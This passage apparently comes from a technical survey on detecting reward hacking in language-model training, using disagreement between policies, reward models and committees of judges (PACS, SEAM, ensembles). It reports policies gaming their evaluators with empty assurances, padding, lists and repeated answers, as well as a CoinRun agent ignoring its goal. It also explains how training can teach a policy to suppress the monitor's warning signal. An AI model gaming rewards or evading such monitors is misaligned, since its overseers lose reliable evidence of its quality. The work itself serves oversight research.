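Suppose the four responses are 40, 42, 25 and 50 tokens long. The reference policy then gives each one an average log-probability of −1 per token, so C's large lead in the reference column comes entirely from being short. Dividing the policy's log-probabilities by length gives −0.75, −0.90, −1.08 and −1.24, which is the same order as the implicit rewards, and PACS flags A again with a score of 1.32. The order matches because the reference policy was correcting only for length in this example.

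Real responses also differ in how common their wording is, and the reference policy seems hard to replace when they do. *RewardBench* (2024) used 14 DPO models to pick the better of two responses, with and without their reference models. Average accuracy was 4.5 to 18 points lower without them. Substituting a similar but wrong reference model lowered accuracy to about chance, so an outsider who guesses at the reference may do worse than one who uses none.

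*RM-Bench* (2024) repeated the comparison on pairs that control for style. It used a concise version, a detailed version and a detailed version with formatting of each good and bad answer, and tested every combination. Four DPO models were right on 58 to 62% of pairs with the reference model and 45 to 54% without it. Ordinary reward models trained on the same data scored 52 to 60%, slightly below the DPO models with the reference model, so the log-ratio did better here than Lin, Razin and their colleagues found.

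*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), by contrast, found no loss from removing the reference model when choosing the best of several sampled responses. However, that test removed it from both training and scoring, whereas the other two tests removed it only when scoring models that had trained with it. The effect may also depend on the kind of question. In RewardBench, removing the reference lowered scores by 10 to 49 points on safety questions but never by more than 2 on reasoning. Many of the reasoning pairs are pieces of code that differ by a token or two, so length could hardly affect which one scores higher.

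A judge with a length bias makes the raw score even harder to interpret. In RM-Bench, the top-scoring reward model of 2024 was right on 89% of pairs when the better answer had the more elaborate style and 47% when the worse one did. Raw log-probability favours short answers, so much of its disagreement with such a judge will be about length.

It is less clear whether to divide the log-ratio by length. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, recommends it because the summed margin grows with the number of tokens even after subtracting the reference. For example, if training raised the log-probability of every token by 0.05 and $\beta$ were 0.1, a 100-token response would gain 0.5 points of implicit reward and a 400-token response would gain 2, solely because of their lengths.

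But that difference may be a real preference. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of length in RLHF, reports that DPO lengthened answers on all three datasets, by 64% on one of them, and dividing by length would hide that increase. Chen and colleagues add that nobody knows how to sample from length-normalized probabilities, so the average doesn't describe what the policy would write. The best choice is probably the form used in training. Limite 1B's developers trained it on the average log-ratio, so the average is the right estimate for that model. For a policy trained with the usual penalty, the derivation gives the sum. Either way, an investigator should check whether the flagged responses are unusually long.

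The choice between log-ratios and averaged log-probabilities affects how many responses are ranked. When Meng and colleagues trained a model with DPO, the two rankings matched on only about half of the training pairs.

### When a large gap is the judge's mistake

To choose training data, Huang and colleagues first used a signed version of $M_1$, which is large when the reward model strongly favours a response and the policy strongly disfavours it. In one of the highest-scoring pairs, the reward model put a wrong answer 6.2 points above the right one, while the policy put the right answer ahead by 5.5. The resulting score of 11.7 was nearly seven times the dataset average, so the method would have prioritised training the policy to prefer the wrong answer.

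Their solution was to compare only the sizes of the margins:

$$M_{AP} = |r_J(y_1)-r_J(y_2)| - |\hat r(y_1)-\hat r(y_2)|.$$

The faulty pair now scores 0.7, below the average of 1.3. Pairs score high when the reward model is confident and the policy is undecided. GPT-4 agreed with the reward model's labels considerably more often on high-scoring pairs. Training on the top 40% of pairs beat training on a random 40% by 2.5 to 7.1 points on two chat benchmarks.

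This score would be nearly backwards as an alarm, which should draw attention to contradictions. In the worked example, it is highest for B and D, on which the policy and judge agree, and lowest for A and C, on which they disagree. Avoiding contradictions made sense for Huang and colleagues because they had no way to get new labels.

Their experiments also could not use the implicit reward before training, because the policy and reference policy are then the same model and every log-ratio is zero. They used the average log-probability per token instead. Any disagreement score computed before reward training faces the same restriction, including the one that Liu and colleagues tested.

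### Using conflicts to choose what to label

*Targeting Misalignment*, published in March 2026 in the proceedings of the AAAI conference, starts with a fairly capable language model (the policy) and a reward model that may be biased. Liu and colleagues treat reward training as a way of combining the two models' knowledge. Where the models agree, training mostly reinforces what the policy already does, and the paper treats this as low-risk because it assumes a strong starting model. Where they conflict, training pushes the policy toward the reward model's preferences, which may make the policy better or worse.

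The paper calls the good cases "complementary knowledge" and the bad ones "shared ignorance". Its examples come from safety training in which each model's data covered only some categories of harm.

| Policy's probability | Reward | Complementary knowledge | Shared ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The reward model rightly promotes a safe answer | The reward model promotes a harmful answer because neither model knows the category |
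| High | Low | The reward model rightly penalizes a harmful answer | The reward model penalizes a harmless answer for some superficial feature |

In one case of shared ignorance, a user asked how to dispose of toxic chemicals without being noticed. The reward model, which had never trained on environmental harm, assigned a high score of 3.91 to an answer with practical advice on concealment. The policy assigned that answer a low probability, though possibly for unrelated reasons.

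The two models still disagree when they share ignorance, unlike when they share an error. If both rank a harmful answer highly, the method counts that as agreement and never sends the answer to a labeller. The method therefore depends heavily on the assumption that agreement is safe, and the overlap in errors that Hossain, Kim and their colleagues measured gives reason to doubt it.

PACS cannot distinguish the two kinds of conflict, so Liu and colleagues get labels for both. Their algorithm works as follows.

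1. Sample several responses to each training prompt from the policy.
2. Compute tau between the policy's log-probabilities and the reward model's scores, and keep prompts below a cut-off.
3. Compute PACS for every response to those prompts, and keep prompts whose average exceeds a second cut-off.
4. If there are more responses than the labelling budget allows, take those with the highest average PACS.
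5. Collect labels, fine-tune the reward model on them, and train the policy against the improved reward model.
6. Repeat while conflicts and budget remain.

(The paper calls tau a "distance", but a high value means agreement.)

A prompt can pass the second cut-off only if the policy tends to give higher probabilities to responses with lower rewards. Over the responses to one prompt, the average squared gap between the two standardized scores is $2-2\rho$, where $\rho$ is their Pearson correlation, so average PACS cannot exceed $\sqrt{2-2\rho}$. Passing a cut-off of 1.6 therefore requires a correlation of −0.28 or lower, which rules out prompts where the two scores are merely uncorrelated.

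### Deliberately partial training

Liu and colleagues built models with known gaps in their training data. For the safety task, they fine-tuned Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, on 7 of the 19 harm categories in PKU-SafeRLHF. The reward model was the much smaller Pythia-1B, trained on 8 categories, one of which was also in the first model's set. A few categories were therefore new to both. For the helpfulness task, they trained each model on 30% of a set of human comparisons from Anthropic, with a 10% overlap in prompts.

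The algorithm sampled eight responses per prompt and ran for one round with no limit on labels. All the labels came from either GPT-4o or a stronger reward model. The stronger reward model also produced the final "gold" scores, where lower is better for safety and higher is better for helpfulness.

| Training | Labels from | Safety (lower is safer) | Helpfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
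| Original reward model only | None | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| Random selection of equal size | Stronger reward model | −0.64 | 1.03 |
| High-conflict selection | Stronger reward model | −2.90 | 3.36 |
| Random selection of equal size | GPT-4o | −1.46 | 1.06 |
| High-conflict selection | GPT-4o | −3.53 | 3.31 |

These results use the strictest PACS cut-off for each task, 1.6 for safety and 1.5 for helpfulness. The comparison with random selection matters most, because extra labels should help however they are chosen. High-conflict selection beat random selection in all twelve comparisons, across three cut-offs, two tasks and two sources of labels. The GPT-4o results also reduce the worry that the method did well only because the same model provided the labels and the final scores.

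The paper's claim that extreme conflicts are the most informative is less well supported. Liu and colleagues base it on their report that stricter cut-offs gave better policies from fewer labels. But random selection also improved with fewer labels, and its safety score went from 2.27 with the largest set to −0.64 with the smallest. Extreme conflicts can't explain that improvement, so something else must have changed with the size of the set.

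### What the experiment says about an alarm

The experiment shows that conflicts between a policy and a reward model are worth labelling. For several reasons, this is a weaker result than showing that such conflicts reveal a policy that has gone wrong.

Liu and colleagues scored the policy before any reward training, so it could not have learned to exploit the reward model. High PACS marks where training is about to change the policy substantially, and any conflict caused by the reward model's flaws will fade as the policy learns those flaws.

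The formula also leaves out the reference policy. The paper motivates PACS by stating that the best policy's probabilities are proportional to $e^{r}$, but in the full formula they are proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Before training, the omission hardly matters because the log-ratio is zero anyway. After training, it can be badly misleading. In the earlier example of plain, padded and flattering answers, the policy was perfectly trained, but its most probable answer had the lowest reward and its least probable had the highest, so tau between its log-probabilities and its own training reward is −1. An alarm based on raw probabilities would indicate complete disagreement between the policy and a reward it had optimized exactly. For a trained policy, the alarm should compute PACS from the implicit reward instead of raw probabilities, though Liu and colleagues did not test this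 version.

Liu and colleagues did measure conflict after training, between each policy and the gold reward model. On helpfulness, average PACS fell fairly steadily as the gold score rose, from 1.85 for the worst policy to about 0.6 for the best two. On safety, where a lower gold score means a safer policy, average PACS did not fall steadily as policies improved. The lowest average, 0.0003, belonged to a policy with a gold score of 1.59, while the policy that scored −2.90 averaged 0.16 and the safest, at −3.53, averaged 0.35. Choosing the policy with the least conflict would therefore have meant choosing one of the less safe ones. They suggest that when a policy becomes safer, the remaining conflicts are subtle and low-stakes.

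The figures may also be unreliable. If average PACS is 0.0003, the two sets of standardized scores are nearly identical, so tau should be close to 1, but the reported tau is 0.002. Tied scores, for example from a policy that gives nearly the same response every time, could produce both numbers. On helpfulness, an average PACS of 1.85 implies a mean correlation of −0.71 or lower, but the reported tau is 0.27. These inconsistencies don't affect the gold scores, but they make the safety table weak evidence for or against conflict.

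### SEAM, an earlier score

In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) introduce a score that weights the judge's mistakes by how likely the policy is to trigger them. Starting from Llama 2 7B, they trained ten policies and ten reward models of increasing quality on Stack Exchange questions, then paired them for reward training. Beyond a certain point, improving the policy or the reward model no longer improved the result.

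To find out why, Lu and colleagues had two of the policies answer 1,000 questions and asked people with computing expertise which answer to each was better. *It Takes Two* says in its abstract that the best reward model disagreed with people 35% of the time, but its results section says about 40%. An appendix reports agreement of 60 to 61% for models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so the higher figure looks right, and larger models did not reduce it. Lu and colleagues describe this as a discrepancy between the policy and the reward model, but they measured the reward model's error on the policies' answers, using people's choices as the standard.

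Their automatic score, SEAM, replaces the people with a known good answer $y^{*}$ and a set of worse answers $y_i$:

$$\mathrm{SEAM}(x) = \sum_i \pi(y_i\mid x)\,\max\{r(x,y_i)-r(x,y^{*}),\,0\}.$$

A worse answer adds to the score only if the reward model rates it above the good one, and it adds more if the policy is likely to write it. This makes the score sensible for predicting reward hacking, since a reward model error does no harm if the policy never encounters it in training. The three versions of the score differ in where the worse answers come from. One uses good answers to 30 similar questions, another prompts GPT-4 for 30 inferior answers, and the third edits text to fool the reward model.

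In practice, Lu and colleagues replaced the probability with the log-probability per token, to avoid penalizing length. That makes every score zero or negative, and they treat the lowest scores as the worst. Taken literally, the change reverses the weighting. Suppose the reward model overrates two bad answers by one point each. If the policy gives one an average log-probability of −2 and the other −9, they contribute −2 and −9, so the answer that the policy would almost never write counts more heavily against the prompt. This may partly explain why the version with edited text worked worst. Its answers had average log-probabilities of −9 to −10, compared with −1.8 and −3.1 for the other two versions.

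Filtering still helped when Lu and colleagues removed the 20% of training prompts with the lowest SEAM scores and repeated the reward training. Performance improved by 4.5%, while removing a random 20% made no significant difference. The version with GPT-4's answers did best. In a second experiment, they kept the low-scoring prompts and added training examples based on them for both models. This beat adding examples for randomly chosen prompts by 4% and did about as well as adding them for every prompt.

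Much of what SEAM detects may come from the prompts rather than the particular policy. When the researchers computed it for three pairings of policy and reward model, any two pairings shared 64 to 72% of their lowest-scoring prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance. An alarm should respond when the policy changes, but a score that mostly picks out difficult questions would respond little. SEAM also ranks prompts only relative to one another, so it provides no absolute threshold for raising an alarm. Finally, it requires a good answer to every prompt, which developers have for a training set but not for future user questions.

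## Adding judges: what a committee's disagreement shows and misses

When a policy disagrees with one judge, the disagreement does not show which of them is wrong, but more judges can help settle it. If several judges agree with each other but not with the policy, the policy is more likely to be wrong. If the judges split, at least one of them is wrong, and the case against the policy is weaker.

Suppose a policy errs on 10% of two-way choices, each of three judges errs on 20%, and the policy's errors are independent of the judges'. When a single judge disagrees with the policy, the policy is wrong 31% of the time. The table shows what three judges add, first when their errors are independent of one another and then when they share half their errors. In the shared case, all three are wrong together on 10% of choices, and each errs independently on the rest.

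| Judges opposing the policy | Share of choices (independent) | Policy wrong (independent) | Share of choices (half shared) | Policy wrong (half shared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 88% | 15% | 41% |
| 2 | 12% | 31% | 5% | 47% |
| 1 | 36% | 2.7% | 22% | 1.4% |
| 0 | 46% | 0.2% | 58% | 1.7% |

If the judges' errors are independent, unanimous opposition is strong evidence against the policy. A two-to-one split against it provides the same evidence as one judge's opposition, because the vote in favor cancels one of the votes against.

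Shared errors undo most of the benefit of adding judges. Unanimous opposition is now slightly weaker evidence against the policy than a two-to-one split, because a split rules out the mistake that all the judges share. More of the policy's errors also go unnoticed, since all three judges endorse 10% of them, compared with less than 1% when the judges' errors are independent.

It would be convenient if the amount of disagreement among the judges showed how much error they share, but it doesn't.

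### What averaging keeps

Afrin and Shihab treat judge $j$'s score for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a sum of three parts:

$$r_j(x,y) = q(x,y) + b_j(x) + e_j(x,y).$$

Here $q$ is the response's true quality, $b_j$ is judge $j$'s general leniency on that prompt, and $e_j$ is an error that depends on the response. Leniency raises a judge's scores for all responses to a prompt equally, so it does not affect how the judge ranks them. But differences in leniency can make judges appear to disagree, so an evaluator should subtract each judge's average score for the prompt before comparing judges.

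Suppose there are $J$ judges, whose errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average pairwise correlation of $\rho$. The error in their mean score then has variance

$$\frac{1+(J-1)\rho}{J}\,\sigma^2.$$

Afrin and Shihab measure disagreement, $D$, as the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean. Once leniency is out of the way, its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho).$$

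The two quantities add up to $\sigma^2$, so for judges of a given accuracy, any error that does not appear as disagreement remains in the average. The same algebra gives the effective number of judges, $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$, which is the number of independent judges whose mean would be equally accurate.

The next table works this out for five judges with an error variance of 1.

| Correlation between judges' errors | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement | Effective number of judges |
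|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 2.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.09 |

A correlation of 0.6 is close to the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured among three frontier models. At that level, five judges give about as much information as one and a half independent ones. The committee in the top row disagrees most and has the most reliable average.

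Each judge's error has a part that all five judges share and a part of its own. At a correlation of 0.6, the shared part has variance 0.60 and the individual part 0.40. Averaging five scores divides the individual variance by five, to 0.08, but leaves the shared variance unchanged, for a total of 0.68. Adding more similar judges, however many, could not lower the total below 0.60.

The table holds the judges' accuracy fixed. Between two committees of equally accurate judges, the one that disagrees more is safer to average. But disagreement can also rise because the judges have become less accurate. If their error variance doubles while the correlation stays at 0.6, disagreement doubles to 0.64 and the error variance of the mean doubles to 1.36. If disagreement within one committee rises from one month to the next, its members may have met responses they cannot judge.

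Afrin and Shihab also measured the overlap in real reward models. They had a committee of four, drawn from three model families, score responses from two small language models. The effective number of judges was 1.56 for one set and 1.49 for the other. They measured errors against a fifth reward model. Its own mistakes would make the committee's errors look more alike than they are, so the true numbers may be somewhat higher.

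### Picking the best of many responses

A committee's errors do more damage when a system uses its scores to choose among responses. The simplest case is best-of-$K$ selection, in which a policy writes $K$ responses and the system keeps the one with the highest mean score. The winner tends to be a response that the committee overrates. Afrin and Shihab prove that, leniency aside, the winner's expected overstatement (its mean score minus its true quality) is at most

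$$\sqrt{2v\ln K},$$

where $v$ is the error variance of the mean. The proof bounds the largest of $K$ errors by the log of a sum of exponentials. For any positive $\lambda$, this gives a limit of $\ln K/\lambda + \lambda v/2$, and the best choice of $\lambda$ produces the formula. It requires that large errors be no more common than under a bell curve with variance $v$.

| Responses to choose from | Bound at correlation 0.6 | Bound at correlation 0 |
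|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.77 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 2.50 | 1.36 |
| 10,000 | 3.54 | 1.92 |

The quality lost by not picking the best candidate is at most twice these amounts. Both limits are loose. If true quality also follows a bell curve with variance 1, the expected overstatement with 100 candidates is about 1.32 at correlation 0.6 and 0.46 at correlation 0. The selected response's average quality is 1.93 at correlation 0.6 and 2.29 at correlation 0, compared with 2.51 for the best candidate.

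The judges' disagreement does not reflect any of this. When the errors follow a bell curve and every pair of judges has the same correlation, the error in the mean is statistically independent of the judges' distances from the mean. Choosing the highest mean score therefore selects for overstatement without changing the expected disagreement. In the example with correlation 0.6, expected disagreement is 0.32 both for a response taken at random and for the highest-scoring of 10,000, so an alarm based on the committee's spread would give no warning of the overstatement.

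Adding judges to a committee can make its scores less inflated without improving its choices much. In the audit with four reward models, going from one judge to four reduced the overstatement with 32 candidates from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The loss of quality relative to the best candidate fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

A second test used school mathematics problems, where correct answers are known. A small model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and a committee of five reward models chose among them. At least one answer was correct on about 37% of the test problems, but choosing by the committee's average score found a correct one on only 10%, 2.8 percentage points more than single judges on average. Taking the lowest score, penalizing disagreement or weighting the judges by their past errors did not reliably beat the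 plain average.

### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Suppose five judges give a padded answer scores of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. The answer may be worth 2.0, and the judges made small, separate errors. Or it may be worth 1.0, and every judge added about a point for length. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can show which is true.

Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. Any function $h(x,y)$ that averages zero over the responses to a prompt can be added to the true quality and subtracted from every judge's error without changing the scores or any statistic based on them. Collecting more prompts or recruiting more judges with the same flaw would not help.

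Detecting an error that all the judges share requires either an assumption about the errors or evidence from outside the committee. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) assumes that, for game-playing agents, the likely size of a reward's error is limited by a quantity that rises with disagreement. This assumption can fail, as with the padded answer, where the judges' disagreement is only 0.02 even if all their scores are a full point too high.

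The outside evidence could be a trusted quality score for each response, but noise in that reference, such as a mistaken label, would look like an error that all the judges share. If five judges have independent errors and the reference has an error variance of 0.25, the error variance of the judges' mean score appears to be 0.45 instead of 0.20. The noise does not change the judges' disagreement, which is calculated without the reference.

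In Afrin and Shihab's correction with two independent references, an evaluator subtracts each reference's score for a response from the committee's mean and multiplies the two differences. If the committee overrates the response, both differences tend to be positive, which makes their product positive too. Noise in one reference affects only one of the differences, so it averages out over many responses. Once the evaluator has removed the effect of leniency by comparing responses to the same prompt, the average product estimates the variance of the committee mean's error.

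In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, the estimate using one reference rose from 0.87 to 1.63 as the reference became noisier, while the estimate using two stayed between 0.62 and 0.63.

The method depends on the references not sharing the committee's flaws. If both references in the five-judge example also contained all of the shared error, the estimate would fall from 0.68 to 0.08. The estimate would then include only what remains of the individual errors, and the audit would miss the shared error it was meant to find.

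Even two reward models from different families may not be independent enough. Afrin and Shihab compared one built on Llama with one built on Mistral. The rank correlation between the two models' scores was 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one model must have been a poor guide to quality on the open-ended ones. A reliable estimate also takes a lot of data. From 80 pairs of answers, they could derive only a guarantee too loose to be useful, and they calculate that a useful one would need roughly 100,000.

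### Reward-model committees in 2022 and 2023

Early experiments on language models tested whether a committee's disagreement at least showed which of its individual judgments were wrong. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) built committees to compare summaries of Reddit posts. They copied one pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a new random final layer, and trained each on a different random half of the training comparisons.

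The first experiment used disagreement to choose which human comparisons to reveal to the committee. At each step, the method drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the one on which the members' predictions varied most. After 4,096 choices, the resulting models were no more accurate than models trained on random comparisons.

That failure had several possible causes, so Gleave and Irving tested the disagreement directly. They trained a model on all the human data and used its predictions to generate new labels, so they knew the correct probability for every comparison. This let them distinguish cases where a committee is unsure because people would divide evenly from cases where its members have not learned what people prefer. Disagreement is supposed to measure only the second kind of uncertainty.

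Disagreement among the committee's members predicted error only weakly. The rank correlation between the two was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. Even at 0.36, disagreement explains only about 13% of the variation in error. The researchers suspected that the members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model. Starting from a pretrained model greatly reduces the data needed, but staying close to it leaves little room for the members to differ. The tests covered only summarization, where random selection may be hard to beat.

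*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used committees as a defence during training. A seven-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human raters and labelled pairs of responses. The researchers used these labels to train committees of five much smaller reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters.

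They compared three ways of turning the five scores into a reward. One was the mean, another was the lowest score, and the third was the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

$$R(x,y) = \bar r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\bigl(r_j(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\bigr)^2.$$

In best-of-$K$ selection with up to 12,500 candidates, the committees improved the final score from the large model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with a single small reward model. With noisy labels, selecting by the mean still led to over-optimization, but selecting by the lowest score or the penalized mean did not. In reinforcement learning, those two rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimization. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

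Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement during reinforcement learning. When they trained on the five models' mean score, the variance among the models rose almost threefold with clean labels and about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. When they trained with noisy labels on the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, the variance rose by only about 20%. This is the best early evidence that a committee's disagreement can warn of reward hacking, although the warning nearly disappears when the reward penalizes disagreement.

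The experiment probably overstates how well committees work, because the same large model supplied both the labels and the final scores. Human raters often have biases, such as a preference for long answers, that every committee member can learn. In this experiment, the final scores would have shared any such bias in the labels, so learning it would have counted as good performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons and varied how much the committee's members had in common. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to three billion parameters. Within each size, they changed only the random seed, which affected the starting parameters and the sample of text. They then trained five reward models from each language model, giving 25 per task and size.

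The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons similar to the training data, but they disagreed about a policy's own outputs. When two reward models from different pretraining runs each scored the same 16 responses to a prompt, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement between reward models' rankings, especially when the KL penalty was weak and when the models came from different pretraining runs.

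Members with different pretraining therefore made a better committee. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the summaries chosen by each method above those of the original model.

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five reward models from one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five reward models from different pretraining runs | 90.0% |

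The larger reward model had learned from the same comparisons as the committee, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used a prompted language model that had never seen those data. Its judgments confirmed the advantage of committees but also showed more reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

Even in the more diverse committees, members had flaws in common. Policies trained to be helpful used lists in roughly half of their responses, up from about 8% in the training data, whether they were trained against the whole committee or against one of three members separately. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. When the researchers rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which presumably gave the policy fewer chances to be wrong.

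The lists were about equally common in the responses that raters preferred and those they rejected, so the members did not simply pick up an obvious pattern in the data. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can capture uncertainty about close calls but underestimate it for examples far from their training data. Reinforcement learning moves the policy toward such examples, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

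Monteiro Paes and colleagues later analyzed this mathematically. Suppose researchers draw reward models at random from those a training process could produce, and train a policy optimally on their average. As the committee grows, the policy's true performance approaches that of a policy trained on the process's average reward, and the gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the committee's size. Even with a very large committee, the policy performs as well as one trained on the true reward only if the process is right on average. In the earlier example of a padded answer with $\beta$ at 0.1, if reward models overrated padding by 0.3 on average, a policy trained with such a committee would still pad 65% of its answers.

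### Results from 2026

More recent work has tested committees of general language models, which differ more from one another than reward models trained on the same dataset do. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a four-billion-parameter model on school mathematics without showing it the correct answers. They asked an evaluator "Is the answer correct?" and used its log probability of answering yes as the reward.

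At first this worked about as well as training on the correct answers, and accuracy rose from roughly 30% to more than 90%. When training continued, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write empty assurances, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or to repeat its final answer many times.

Rentschler and Roberts then tried a committee of four evaluators from different developers, made up of the policy itself and three fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward was less erratic, but accuracy still collapsed late in training as the committee's score rose. The policy had learned phrasings that most evaluators endorsed.

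Averaging logs gives a dissenting evaluator a lot of influence. If three evaluators put the probability of a correct answer at 90% and the fourth puts it at 1%, the ordinary average is 68%, but the average of the logs corresponds to 29%. The policy therefore had a strong incentive to score well with every evaluator, but favouring unanimity did not prevent the collapse. Rentschler and Roberts did not report how far the evaluators disagreed, so we don't know whether their disagreement would have given any warning.

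Giving the single evaluator some correct answers worked much better than adding three judges. Accuracy remained stable when 10% of the evaluator's prompts included the correct answer, and declined slightly when only 1% did. This fits the proof that a shared error can only be identified with information from outside the scores.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence in *Pessimism's Paradox* that disagreement tracks hacking. They trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with DPO at three values of $\beta$ (a higher $\beta$ is meant to keep the policy closer to its reference). They trained each version further against the average score from three small reward models, and measured its true performance on mathematics problems.

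| $\beta$ in the first stage | Average disagreement | Hacking damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| 1.00 | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| 2.38 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

Disagreement and damage rise together, but not in proportion. Between the last two rows, damage more than triples while disagreement goes up by 3%. A threshold on disagreement would hardly distinguish the worst run from the middle one.

The evidence for even this ordering is weak. Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation between $\beta$ and damage and call it statistically significant, but with only three settings, a given order would occur by chance one time in six. They also tested models from only one family.

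The damage measure has problems too. It adds up the periods when the reward exceeded true performance, each measured relative to its starting value. The gap between the two was negative for most of the training. The paper describes a negative gap as the reward overestimating performance, the reverse of its own definition. In one run the gap reached about minus three million. That could happen if the policy got every problem wrong at the first measurement, because the formula would then divide later accuracy by a tiny constant.

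Afrin and Shihab tested whether a committee's disagreement helps in choosing training data. They used DPO to train one set of policies on prompts where the committee disagreed and another on random prompts. Over three pairs of training runs, the disagreement-based policies scored higher by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The average gain was 0.023, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.023 to 0.069, so the test neither establishes nor rules out a benefit. The more encouraging results in *Targeting Misalignment* came from conflicts between a policy and a reward model, which may carry different information from conflicts among judges.

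### What training does to the signal

A policy trained on a committee's mean score learns the committee's mistakes, just as it would learn those of a single reward model used for training. Its disagreement with the committee therefore disappears, leaving only the disagreement among the members as a warning signal.

Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues both found that disagreement among the judges can rise. In the five-judge example, the judges' individual errors get larger as the policy moves towards responses they are less able to assess. A sharp rise during training is a good reason to stop and look at the outputs. A steady reading is much less informative, because the policy may be exploiting an error that all the judges share, as in the best-of-10,000 calculation.

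When developers penalize a committee's disagreement during training, they also train the policy to avoid triggering the warning signal. The policy learns to prefer responses on which the members agree, which include both good responses and shared mistakes. Coste and colleagues still got better policies this way, so the penalty can be worthwhile. But low disagreement is then partly a result of the training, so it isn't independent evidence that the policy is sound.

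Selection can have the same effect without further training. If a team saves 50 versions of a policy and releases the one with the least disagreement, it favours versions whose errors the committee shares. A system that samples many responses and shows users the one with the most agreement favours shared errors in the same way.

It therefore makes sense to reserve some judges for the alarm and keep their scores out of training, response selection and choosing which version to release. They should preferably come from separate pretraining runs, and at least one should have information that the training committee lacked. Reserved judges can still share errors with the training committee, so somebody has to check a sample of their verdicts.

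It is most efficient for an expert to start by checking cases where all the judges oppose the policy. In the opening example, the judges are wrong in 12% of these cases if their errors are independent and in 59% if they share half of them. An expert who checks 30 such cases would expect to find about four mistakes by the judges if their errors are independent and 18 if half are shared, which is enough to tell the two situations apart. This check cannot find errors that the policy shares with every judge, because those occur in cases where everyone agrees. In the example with shared errors, fewer than one in 50 of those cases contain such an error, so finding them takes many more labels.

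## Testing the alarm on policies known to have gone wrong

To test the alarm, researchers need policies they know are faulty and comparable sound ones that shouldn't set it off. Several published tests include one or both kinds of policy, but they measure something other than disagreement between a policy's implied preferences and an outside judge. They are still useful here, partly because some show how a detector can seem to work when it doesn't.

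### A test procedure

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* provides a model for this test. It gives a detector a set of good and bad policies and measures how well the detector tells them apart without access to the true reward. The steps below adapt that design to the disagreement alarm.

1. Plant a failure. For reward hacking, train policies on a reward with a known flaw, such as a bonus for length. For goal misgeneralization, train them where a misleading cue always accompanies the goal, then test them where the two come apart.
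2. Train a healthy twin for each faulty policy, with the same starting model and amount of training but without the flaw or the misleading cue.
3. Save versions throughout training, and measure the true quality of each one using a source that plays no part in the alarm.
4. Set the alarm's threshold on a separate group of healthy policies.
5. Hide the labels and compute the disagreement score for every saved version.
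6. Run simple baselines on the same versions: flagging at random at the same rate, average response length, and distance from the reference policy.
7. Record when the alarm first goes off and when true quality first falls.

The twins and the baselines both guard against mistaking distance from the reference policy for a fault. Any policy that has trained for a long time is far from its reference policy, so if the faulty policies have trained for longer than the sound ones, a detector could separate the two groups just by measuring that distance.

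An alarm serves as a warning only if it goes off before the policy gets worse. In the medical training run that Yang and colleagues tracked, the stronger judge's score peaked at about step 240. An alarm at step 200 would have given the developers time to stop training before the score fell, but after an alarm at step 400 they could only have gone back to an earlier version.

The number of policies matters more than the number of responses, since a thousand responses from one hacked policy are only one example of a failure. With ten faulty and ten healthy policies, a detector that scores policies at random would reach an AUROC of 73% or more about one time in twenty, regardless of the number of responses per policy.

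The labels should also distinguish a wrong goal from lost competence. Langosco and colleagues tested a definition that compares how probable a policy's behaviour is if it has a goal and if it doesn't. They used a small grid world where any open square could be the goal. The probability that a policy was pursuing a goal was above 99.9% for one that went reliably to the goal's old location, and about 7% for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, where researchers have to judge from the behaviour.

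### CoinRun and the coin that stopped mattering

The best-known example of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. The character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

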